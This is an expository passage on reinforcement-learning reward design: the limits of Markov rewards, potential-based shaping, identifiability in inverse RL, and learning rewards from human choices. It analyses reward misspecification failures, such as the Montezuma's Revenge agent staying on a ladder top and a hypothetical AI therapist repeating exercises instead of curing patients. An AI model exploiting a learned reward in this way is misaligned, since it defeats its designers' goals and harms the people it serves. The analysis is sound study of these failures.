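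Their main example concerns completeness. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and the same may be true of a walk on the beach and breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. A designer who writes down a reward function has to put things like happiness and justice on one scale.

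A defender of the hypothesis could reply that an agent has to do something. If Alice cannot compare the walk with the breakfast, she can give them equal rewards and let Bob pick either. But if the two were exactly equal, slightly better coffee at breakfast would make breakfast the better option. If Alice still has no preference after the coffee improves, no pair of numbers describes her view. Equal rewards would let Bob act, but they would replace her view with a different one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask only that designers who use rewards know what they are giving up and consider other ways of describing goals.

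### Goals with a strict order of priority

Some people want safety to come before everything else, so that no amount of speed or profit could make up for any extra danger. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) formalize this as an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. Such a goal violates continuity, because no gamble that includes the disaster is ever as good as a safe option.

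A large penalty does not have the same effect. Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 1,000,000 for an accident and an extra reward of 1 for taking a short cut. The robot will take the short cut whenever doing so raises the probability of an accident by less than one in a million. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero.

In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences that satisfy the other three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions but not continuity need a list of numbers instead of one. The numbers are compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough for a single disastrous outcome. The first measures the probability of staying safe, and the second, which matters only when the first is tied, measures everything else. In their example, an agent with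 four moves left gives up a high reward on one side of a map because the other side is safer. From another square, where both directions are equally dangerous, it goes for the reward.

Much of the ordinary theory still holds after this change. For example, there is still a policy that assigns one action to each state and is optimal wherever the agent starts.

But a person who gave safety strict priority would never cross a road to buy an ice cream. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that a single number may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it does not change. For instance, if the safest route's risk of an accident is at least one in a thousand lower than any other route's, a large enough penalty for accidents will always make the robot choose it.

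### Caution about risk

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes the average return, so it prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a certain 5. Skalse and Abate consider whether a designer who prefers the certain 5 can make the agent cautious by changing the reward function. Economists describe caution with a utility curve that flattens as the total grows, such as a square root. Under a square root, the first $100 adds 10 units of utility, but a second $100 adds only about 4.

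For a single payment, the designer can do this by setting the reward to the square root of the amount. When payments accumulate, the reward for the same $100 would have to be 10 if the agent had earned nothing and about 4 if it had already earned $100. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward function can do this in general. If two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then the returns of one are the returns of the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Taking the square root of the returns preserves their order but doesn't fit this form, so it is ruled out.

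Silver and colleagues, however, state that a single reward can represent risk-averse preferences. Both claims are right, but they define the state differently. If the state includes the agent's earnings so far, a reward function can give 10 for the first $100 and 4 for the second $100.

Bowling and colleagues give the same remedy for a related case. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2. If the designer cares enough about predictability, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. The agent can follow this plan only if its state records the first reward.

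Better memory does not help with every kind of caution. Many people would take $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but would also take a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so this pattern violates independence. It is a version of the Allais paradox, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan give as a reason to doubt that condition. A defender of independence can treat the pattern as another case of human irrationality, but that will not persuade someone who wants certainty for its own sake. The theorem cannot settle the disagreement because it assumes independence.

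### Keeping options open

"You should always be able to return to the start" is a sensible instruction for a robot exploring a building. It requires the robot to keep a route back open, but not to take it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal because they concern what could happen as well as what does happen.

A reward function can express the instruction in any one building. The designer works out which rooms have no way back and penalizes entering them. In another building those rooms will be different, so the same penalties will be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an ordinary reward function in each environment, but that no single reward function works in all of them unless the task does not really depend on what is possible.

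Skalse and Abate argue that a defender of reward functions should not settle for a different one in each environment, because that defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent pursue a task in a world that nobody has mapped. Their objection is strong when the designer does not know the environment, but weak for something like a board game, whose rules are public. They also have a practical reason for wanting modal tasks. A robot trained in simulation for work in the real world would do better to avoid states close to danger, not just dangerous ones, because the simulation may understate the risks.

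Modal goals, which concern what an agent could do, are hard to express in the framework of Bowling and colleagues. Suppose one robot could have gone back and another could not. If neither tried, they may have exactly the same history, and preferences over histories cannot distinguish them unless the observations include whether the way back is open. The difficulty therefore comes from the assumption that goals are preferences about what happens, which the framework makes before it introduces any of the five conditions.

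### Several objectives at once

Suppose a father has ten hours to divide between two children and wants the child who gets less to have as much as possible. Giving all ten hours to either child scores 0, because the other gets nothing. Tossing a coin for the ten hours gives each child an average of 5, so if he judges plans by these averages, the coin toss is better than either of the options it chooses between. No weighted sum of the children's hours can rank the plans this way, because it always scores a random choice between two plans somewhere between the scores of those plans.

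Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward function can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives only if that ranking is the same as one given by a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from a few degenerate cases, this excludes rules that maximize the lowest score, put objectives in a strict order of priority, count how many targets a policy meets, or maximize one objective once another has reached a required minimum.

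Vamplew and colleagues point out that a weighted sum never selects some compromises. Suppose the father could also see both children every day, but would lose two of his ten hours travelling between them, leaving 4 hours for each. If the weights add up to 1, this plan always scores 4, while giving all ten hours to the child with the larger weight scores at least 5. He may still prefer the compromise, because he sees both children every day.

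Silver and colleagues anticipated such objections. They answered that methods for several objectives solve special cases, which a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward would also cover. Vamplew and colleagues argue instead that the single reward is the special case, because a single number is a list of length one and a method that can handle lists can also handle it.

An agent with several rewards still needs a rule for choosing between policies, and the dispute is more about that rule than about the number of rewards. If the rule satisfies the five conditions, then by the theorem of Bowling and colleagues a single reward gives the same ranking of policies, so the list of rewards expresses nothing extra. If the rule breaks one of the conditions, the list does express more, and its defenders need to explain why breaking that condition is reasonable.

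A goal with a budget can violate independence. Suppose a commuter wants to get home as fast as possible while spending no more than $10 a day on average. If she chooses between an $8 bus and a faster $15 taxi, she has to take the bus. But if she will walk home for free on half the days anyway, the bus plan costs $4 a day on average and the taxi plan $7.50. Both are within the budget, so she prefers the taxi. Mixing both options with the same third one has reversed her preference, which independence rules out. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example of the same kind to argue that goals with constraints do not always fit their notion of a goal.

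Many people would say that the commuter is simply keeping to a budget. A defender of reward functions can answer that the budget stands for other things she wants to buy, and that a reward function that included them would need no fixed limit. This is plausible for money, but less so for a legal limit on pollution, where the designer may have no view about how much extra speed would justify a little more pollution.

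Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when the weights on the objectives change. An agent that learns the successor representation has a similar advantage, because it can recalculate its values when the rewards change. This advantage affects how fast an agent learns but doesn't change which goals a reward can express.

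An agent can still pursue goals that no single Markov reward function can express, but its designer has to describe them another way. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk aversion and some modal tasks.

### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho interpret these results by comparing goals with language. Linguists distinguish syntax, the form of expressions and the rules for combining them, from semantics, their meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but describe the same event. On this account, rewards are syntactic, and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The agent combines its rewards into values, which get their meaning from the preference ordering they represent. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they represent the same ordering.

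On their account, choosing a reward function means choosing a notation for goals, and different notations suit different purposes. Markov rewards can express fewer goals than some alternatives, but they make values easy to calculate because the Bellman equation applies. Temporal logic formulas can specify that one event must happen before another. Abel and Ho give the example of two resolutions, to eat out less and to cook at home more. These amount to much the same thing, but the second is easier to plan from because it is simpler to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

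How much of a reward function is just notation depends on which preferences we take it to express. If only the best behaviour in one environment matters, very different reward functions can mean the same thing. If all preferences over histories matter, as they do for Bowling and colleagues, we can change only the unit of measurement. Neither case implies that the goal is arbitrary. English speakers could have used another word for dogs, but someone who wants to warn a visitor about the dog still has to use the word that means "dog".

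## What happens when value is written into the reward

A chess program that gets a reward only for winning has to play whole games before it learns anything. Its designer knows that an extra knight usually helps, and may want to reward captures too. A knight matters only because it makes winning more likely, so rewarding its capture puts a guess about value into the reward function. One way of adding such a guess provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but a similar-looking way can produce an agent that never reaches its goal.

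### Potential-based shaping

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at its value. Whenever the agent moves from s to a next state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent therefore receives a bonus for moving to a state with a much higher potential and a penalty for moving back. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every Markov decision process, whatever potential the designer chooses. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

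Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The additions to its return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Each later potential cancels in the same way, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

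Jenner and colleagues compare this to potential energy in physics. The energy needed to carry a load up a hill against gravity depends on the heights of the start and finish, not on the path between them.

In the snack example, the optimal values at γ = 0.9 are 9 for A and 10 for B. Suppose the designer uses these values as the shaping potential and gives the end a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
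|---|---|---|---|
| Take the snack at A | 5 | 0 − 9 = −9 | −4 |
| Go on from A to B | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Finish from B | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Under the new reward, going on and finishing each earn 0, and the snack earns −4. The agent can choose correctly by taking whichever action has the higher immediate reward, without considering the future, because the new optimal value of both states is 0. The −4 is the snack's original value, 5, minus the value of the best action, 9. Researchers call this difference the advantage of an action.

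A designer who can write down this potential has already solved the problem. With a rougher guess, the agent still has to learn the difference between the true values and the guess. If the potentials were 6 for A and 8 for B, the new optimal values would be 3 and 2.

The two reward functions favour the same behaviour but give very different impressions of what the agent is after. Under the original one, finishing is worth 10 and the snack is a smaller good. Under the new one, nothing is worth having and the snack is something to avoid.

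The theorem requires every state that ends an episode to have a potential of 0, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. If the designer instead gives the final state after the snack a potential of 10, the snack earns 5 + 9 − 9 = 5 while going on still earns 0, so the agent takes the snack. This happens because an agent gives back a state's potential only when it leaves that state, and it never leaves a final state.

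*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent going round in a circle can earn a positive shaping reward at every step, although people sometimes say it earns none. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of −10 receives an extra −9 + 10 = 1 at every step. If it stays forever, the discounted total is 10. An agent that immediately moves to a state with a potential of 0 and stays there receives the same 10 at once, so sitting still gives it no advantage.

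Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that an addition to the reward must have this form if it is to be safe whatever the environment's dynamics are. Jenner and colleagues showed that this still holds if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as the agent could control which of the possible next states it reaches. The designer has much more freedom in a single known environment. For instance, cutting the snack's reward from 5 to 1 is not shaping, but going on is still the best choice.

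### The same help without changing the reward

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a designer can get the effect of shaping by changing the agent's initial estimates instead. The proof compares two agents that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking a particular action in a particular state. One agent receives shaping rewards, while the other receives only the ordinary rewards but starts with each Q-value higher by the potential of the state.

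Suppose the shaped agent starts with estimates of 0, and the other agent starts with 9 for both actions at A and 10 for finishing from B. Both use a step size of 0.5 and try the snack. The shaped agent receives −4, so its estimate for the snack falls from 0 to −2. The other agent receives 5, so its estimate falls from 9 to 7. Both estimates dropped by 2, and both agents now prefer to go on.

Wiewiora showed that this match lasts as long as the two agents have the same experiences. They will also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Nearly all common rules meet this condition, including the rule of usually choosing the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picking one at random.

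So a potential works as an initial estimate of value, even though the agent receives it as reward, and a bad estimate can mislead the agent. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected and it moves on to others.

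### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding the same number c to every reward raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ), so the policies' ranking stays the same. This is a case of shaping in which every state has a potential of −c/(1 − γ).

When episodes can end, the final state must have a potential of 0, so this argument fails. The commuter at the bus stop receives −1 for every step, which makes waiting worth −3 and walking −4. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the commuter receives +1 per step, so waiting is worth 3 and walking 4, and she should walk even though it is slower. If she could also wander as long as she liked, the best policy would be never to go home.

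The constant changes the best policy because the agent stops receiving it when the episode ends. A positive constant makes longer episodes more attractive, and a negative one makes them less attractive. In the snack example, subtracting 5 from every reward makes the snack worth 0 and continuing worth −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, so the agent should take the snack.

### What behaviour reveals about reward

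If different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, someone watching an agent may be unable to tell which one it has. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers have long known that the problem has no unique answer. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem in 1964.

Suppose an observer sees an agent pass up the snack, go on to B and finish. The agent may like the snack but expect something better at the end, or it may dislike snacks and care about nothing else, as in the table of shaped rewards. It may even have no preferences, because every policy is optimal if every reward is 0. The observer cannot tell from this behaviour whether finishing is the agent's goal or a side effect of avoiding the snack.

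*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyzes how far behavior determines the reward function for agents that take better actions more often but sometimes take worse ones. These agents reveal more about their reward than perfect ones do, because the frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the others. But even if an observer knows the agent's policy and environment exactly, they can pick any value function, and exactly one reward function will produce both that value function and the observed policy.

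With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to infer from an agent's behaviour. The probabilities of the k actions in a state add up to 1, so each state supplies only k − 1 independent facts. That leaves one unknown per state, which is the state's value. Behaviour shows how the agent ranks its options by immediate reward and the value of what follows combined, but not how much comes from each.

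*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares how much different kinds of evidence reveal about the reward function. Perfectly optimal behaviour is among the least informative. Noisy behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change, potential-based shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of a chance event without altering the average.

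They also point out that the ambiguity is often harmless. If the observer only wants to train a new agent for the same environment, any reward function with the right optimal policies will do. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial trades. To predict its effect, an economist has to know how much investors want to trade, not just how they have traded so far.

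#### Evidence that narrows it down

Watching a less patient agent with the same rewards can show which explanation is right. At γ = 0.4, an agent that receives 10 for finishing takes the snack, because continuing is worth only 4. An agent that receives −4 for the snack and 0 for everything else still continues.

Changing the environment can help too. Suppose going on from A now leads straight to the end instead of to B. An agent that likes the snack will take it, since nothing better comes later anymore, while an agent that merely dislikes it will still go on.

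This test assumes that the reward for going on stays 0 wherever it leads. If rewards can depend on the next state, the shaping formula gives −9 for going straight from A to the end. The shaped agent would then take the snack as well, because −4 is better than −9. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell guarantees this match in every layout, so no change of layout can reveal shaping of that kind.

Cao and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that rewards depend only on the current state and action. They prove that an observer can then recover the reward function, up to an added constant, from two agents that share it but have different discount factors or sufficiently different environments. Rolland and colleagues turn "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check, based on the rank of a matrix built from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount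 factors. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who can also choose the environments, such as a psychologist who watches a mouse in one maze after another. If the psychologist can build any maze, a few are enough to remove the ambiguity that comes from the choice of environment.

Some preferences stay hidden however many agents the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. An extra reward on sunny days doesn't change how the commuter should travel, because she cannot make the sun shine, so she behaves the same as someone who does not care about the weather.

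All these results also assume that the agents pursue a reward function in the way the observer supposes, but Skalse and colleagues note that people rarely do.

#### Asking instead of watching

An observer can also show someone two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. Under the original rewards, taking the snack has earned 5 so far and moving from A to B has earned 0. Under the shaped rewards, they have earned −4 and 0. A person who judges only by reward so far will prefer the snack under the original rewards and the move under the shaped ones. This is also why Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which covers rankings of unfinished histories as well as complete ones, leaves so little choice of reward.

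Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every move that can actually happen, provided people's mistakes follow a particular pattern in which closer calls produce more errors. But the result also assumes that people ignore what will happen next when they judge a move. Someone who sees the agent arrive at B and knows that 10 is one step away will probably not rate the move at 0.

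### How learning from choices turns value into reward

Many AI systems learn from reward functions that were themselves trained on human choices, because writing a good one by hand is hard. In the usual method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour. A program then looks for rewards that best predict their choices, assuming that the probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ is

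σ(sum of rewards in h − sum of rewards in h′)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Clips with equal sums should each win half the time, and a clip whose sum is higher by 2 should win about 88% of the time.

People's choices often differ from what the method predicts. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a robot that earns a reward only for reaching the corner of a grid. In every clip where it doesn't get there, the rewards sum to 0, so the method predicts that people will have no preference between these clips. But people would prefer a clip in which the robot moves towards the corner. Similarly, someone choosing a car considers how well it will age.

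In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value they attach to its last state. This value is their own estimate of what will follow, and it can be wrong.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove what reward the program learns when people choose this way but the program assumes that they add up rewards. Suppose both clips show a single move from the same state, one to x and the other to y. The reward for the starting state appears in both clips and cancels out. People then choose x with probability σ(V(x) − V(y)), where V is their estimate of value. The program models this probability as σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)), where r̂ is the learned reward. With unlimited data the two probabilities must match, so the learned rewards of x and y differ by as much as their values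 do. If the comparisons link all the states together, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

In longer clips, some of the true reward also counts, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value. Either way, it assigns reward to a state itself even when people like that state only for what it leads to.

### Why a difference is safe and a bonus is not

Unlike shaping, rewarding an agent for being in valuable states can stop it from finishing its task. Suppose that in the snack example the agent can also wait at B for a reward of 0, and the designer adds a bonus at every step equal to the value of the agent's state. Finishing from B at once earns 10 plus a bonus of 10, or 20 in all. Waiting there for ever earns a bonus of 10 per step, which at γ = 0.9 adds up to 100. The agent therefore never finishes, even though B was valuable only because the agent could finish from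 there.

With shaping, each step of waiting at B earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, while finishing earns 0. The agent receives credit for reaching B but loses it at the next step, whether it leaves or stays. If it stays, it gets back only a discounted credit.

The matrix formula for values, V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, shows the difference exactly. Shaping adds γPΦ − Φ to the expected rewards, which equals −(I − γP)Φ. Multiplying by (I − γP)⁻¹ leaves −Φ, so P, the only part that depends on the policy, cancels out. A bonus of Φ at every step adds (I − γP)⁻¹Φ to the values, which is the expected discounted sum of the potentials of the states the agent visits. This sum depends on the policy, and the agent can increase it by spending more time in states with a high potential.

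Value already includes future rewards, so a per-step bonus for value counts the same future reward again at every step the agent delays collecting it.

For this reason, learning the wrong quantity from human choices is not always harmful. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study people who judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one. The usual method then learns each action's advantage and treats it as a reward. In the snack example, the advantages are the shaped rewards of 0, 0 and −4, and the best policy stays the same.

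This holds only if the advantages are accurate, though. Marklund and colleagues report that agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly in Knox and colleagues' episodic tasks. One danger is that every correct step should earn exactly 0, so if the program wrongly gives a loop of steps a reward slightly above 0, repeating the loop can earn more than finishing.

### A small mixture with a large effect

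Marklund and colleagues' main example shows how little value it can take to spoil a reward function. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over the long run. There are three states:

- The *common state* has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches the instrumental goal.
- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
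- The *terminal goal* has a large reward M. Afterwards the agent always goes back to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends 100 steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the others. It earns 99 in every round of 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

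The value of a state here is the total reward an agent can expect above its long-run average if it starts there and acts optimally. Only differences between values matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0. The instrumental goal then has a value of 97.06 and the terminal goal 99.03. The instrumental goal gives a reward of -1, but it is almost as valuable as the terminal goal because it is only one step away from it.

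Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. Here r is the true reward and V* is the optimal value. The number β is the degree of conflation. The numbers c and k allow for changes of scale and added constants, which make no difference to which policy has the highest average. With c = 1 and k = 0, the example gives:

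| β | Learned reward, instrumental goal | Learned reward, terminal goal | Average learned reward for moving on | Average learned reward for staying at the instrumental goal | True average of the policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 99.99 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 8.81 | 99.90 | 1.07 | 8.81 | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 99.03 | 1.92 | 97.06 | −1 |

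When value makes up a tenth of the mixture, the learned reward still ranks the terminal goal far above the instrumental goal. But the agent can visit the terminal goal only once in about 102 steps, while it can collect 8.81 at every step by staying at the instrumental goal. So it stays there and gets the worst possible result. The agent switches to this behavior when β is about 0.02.

Marklund and colleagues prove the general version for this example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximizes the learned reward has a true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε is small enough. But at a given M and ε, a small enough degree of conflation is harmless, as in the row for β = 0.01.

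Another theorem combines this example with the result about human choices. If people choose between single moves by their value, and their values are correct, the program learns a reward with β = 1. The outcome is then the worst possible whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). This is a much weaker requirement, as M only has to exceed about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. Even if the agent gets out of the common state half the time it tries, an M of 3 is enough. People who understand the task perfectly and answer every question sensibly can still produce a reward function that leads to the worst policy.

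### How far the example reaches

The theorems about the worst possible average apply only to this three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They suggest that the danger is greatest when an agent cannot often revisit high-reward states but can easily revisit high-value states with rewards well below average.

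Their clearest real case comes from Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 experiments with learned rewards in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player must climb a ladder to get the key needed to complete the level, after which the game ends. The learned reward function gave a high reward at the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. This fits the theory well, since the agent could stand on the top rung for any length of time but could reach the end only once.

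Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer and longer. A program that learned from therapists' transcripts might reward each short success. It could then collect more reward by repeating one-minute exercises than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming. They note that a company that noticed this behaviour would fix it, but they worry that the program might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

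A better model of how people choose could prevent some of this. Marklund and Van Roy suggest learning the reward and the person's value estimates together, as separate functions. The two can be separated because value counts only for the last state of a clip, while rewards count along the way. If two clips end in the same state, that state's value cancels out, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards.

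Reward can be separated from value even when people are wrong about the world. In one of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, close to the treasure. The person therefore prefers clips in which the robot heads left. A program that interprets these choices as advantages, and has a correct model of the grid, will assign a large reward to the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's method instead assigns the left edge a high estimated value, and the learned reward still favours only the treasure. Their proof requires the person to judge every clip by the same expectations about what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues add that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in an environment like their three-state example a small error would be enough to keep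 the agent at the instrumental goal.

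## Why some reward functions work better than others

Rewarding a means ruined the agent's behavior in the three-state example, but it can also help. Suppose the agent in the snack example looks only one step ahead. At A it compares 5 for the snack with 0 for going on, so it takes the snack. Its designer, who wants to collect as much of the original reward as possible, gets 5. The designer values the move to B only as a means, but if the designer raises the agent's reward for it from 0 to 6, the agent moves to B and finishes, and the designer gets 10.

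An agent that looks two steps ahead doesn't need the extra 6, because it already takes the 10 into account. How well a reward function works therefore depends on both the agent that learns from it and what the designer wants. For both reasons, the third reading of "arbitrary", that any reward function would serve as well as another, is false.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of a reward function as a search, which later work calls the optimal reward problem. It starts from a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life, for example by counting its meals. There is also a learning agent with all its limitations, a range of environments it might live in, and a set of candidate reward functions. For each candidate r, a computer puts the agent into a randomly chosen environment, lets it learn from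 r for a lifetime, and scores the resulting history h with F. It repeats this many times and takes the average. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average:

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

The agent learns only from its built-in reward, r, and never receives the outer measure, F. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe F as evaluating the agent's behaviour and r as guiding it. One candidate reward function rewards the agent directly for whatever F counts, so the best candidate can't do worse than that one. The experiments tested whether any other candidate does better.

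In one of them, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry, and water added nothing. But the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and after a drink it became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one came out on top:

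| State | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, which is nearly all the time, its reward is 0.04 lower on each step when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one had a penalty of this kind, and fitness was highest at a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, agents drank so often that they had too little time to eat. The search scored each reward function by the meals that resulted, so it favored penalties that encouraged drinking as a means to eating and rejected those that made agents drink so much that they ate less.

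An agent rewarded only for food could in principle have learned that water is valuable, since drinking leads to eating. With the best reward function, it didn't have to learn this, because water is useful in every one of these environments and the search could build that fact into the reward. The water's location varies between environments, so each agent had to learn it during its own life, as part of its values.

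The small negative rewards mattered, even though adding a constant to every reward would not change the best policy here. The agents' estimates started close to 0, which was too high if ordinary steps earned slightly less than 0, and overestimates make an agent explore. Food-based rewards that gave exactly 0 for hunger did very poorly, presumably because they did not encourage this exploration.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), found a much larger gap in another simulation. A bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm is at the far end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are in the same square. It plans with a model learned from experience, but the model uses only the bird's current observation, so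 it has no record of where the bird has already looked.

The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
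| Nothing (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the best reward function, a bird earned about 0.89 for repeating an action after ten steps, six times as much as for eating a worm. Yet it ate more than 370 times as many worms as a bird rewarded only for eating. The second bird usually got stuck because its model predicted food where it had found food before, so it had no reason to look elsewhere. Even wandering at random worked better.

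Potential-based shaping could not have helped the bird. Shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, even in the bird's mistaken model. The bird already plans far enough ahead, so it would have chosen the same bad plan. The one-step agent in the snack example has the right model but does not look far enough ahead, so shaping would have worked as well as the extra 6.

### Letting evolution do the search

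Singh and colleagues tried thousands of candidate reward functions one after another, but natural selection can also do the searching. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a population of agents on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, and carnivores. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and describe its design in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent had two small neural networks, an action network that chose its moves and an evaluation network that rated its current situation. Agents inherited both, but only the action network changed during their lives. Learning made a move more likely in future if the rating rose after it, and less likely if the rating fell.

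These agents evolved to treat plants as good and carnivores as bad without anyone programming them to, because agents whose evaluation networks got this wrong tended to die before they could reproduce. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that an animal's way of evaluating its actions, which they call its motivation system, must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

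Strictly speaking, the rating that Ackley and Littman's agents inherited was closer to a value function than a reward function, because the agents learned from changes in it. An agent gained nothing by staying in a highly rated place, just as a shaped agent gains nothing by waiting at B.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each version and stopped any trial that reached 2,000 steps. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average. Those that only learned lasted 1,015, those that only evolved lasted 837, and agents that moved at random lasted 864. Evolution alone did not help, and adding it to learning gained only about 60 steps. Some of that gain may come from inherited habits in the action network rather than from better evaluations. The design of the learner mattered more, since populations that learned and evolved lasted 1,277 steps when the researchers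 replaced both networks with short lists of rules.

### Why only limited agents benefit

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that an artificial agent's goals should often differ from its designer's when the agent is limited in some way, and that the right difference depends on the limitation.

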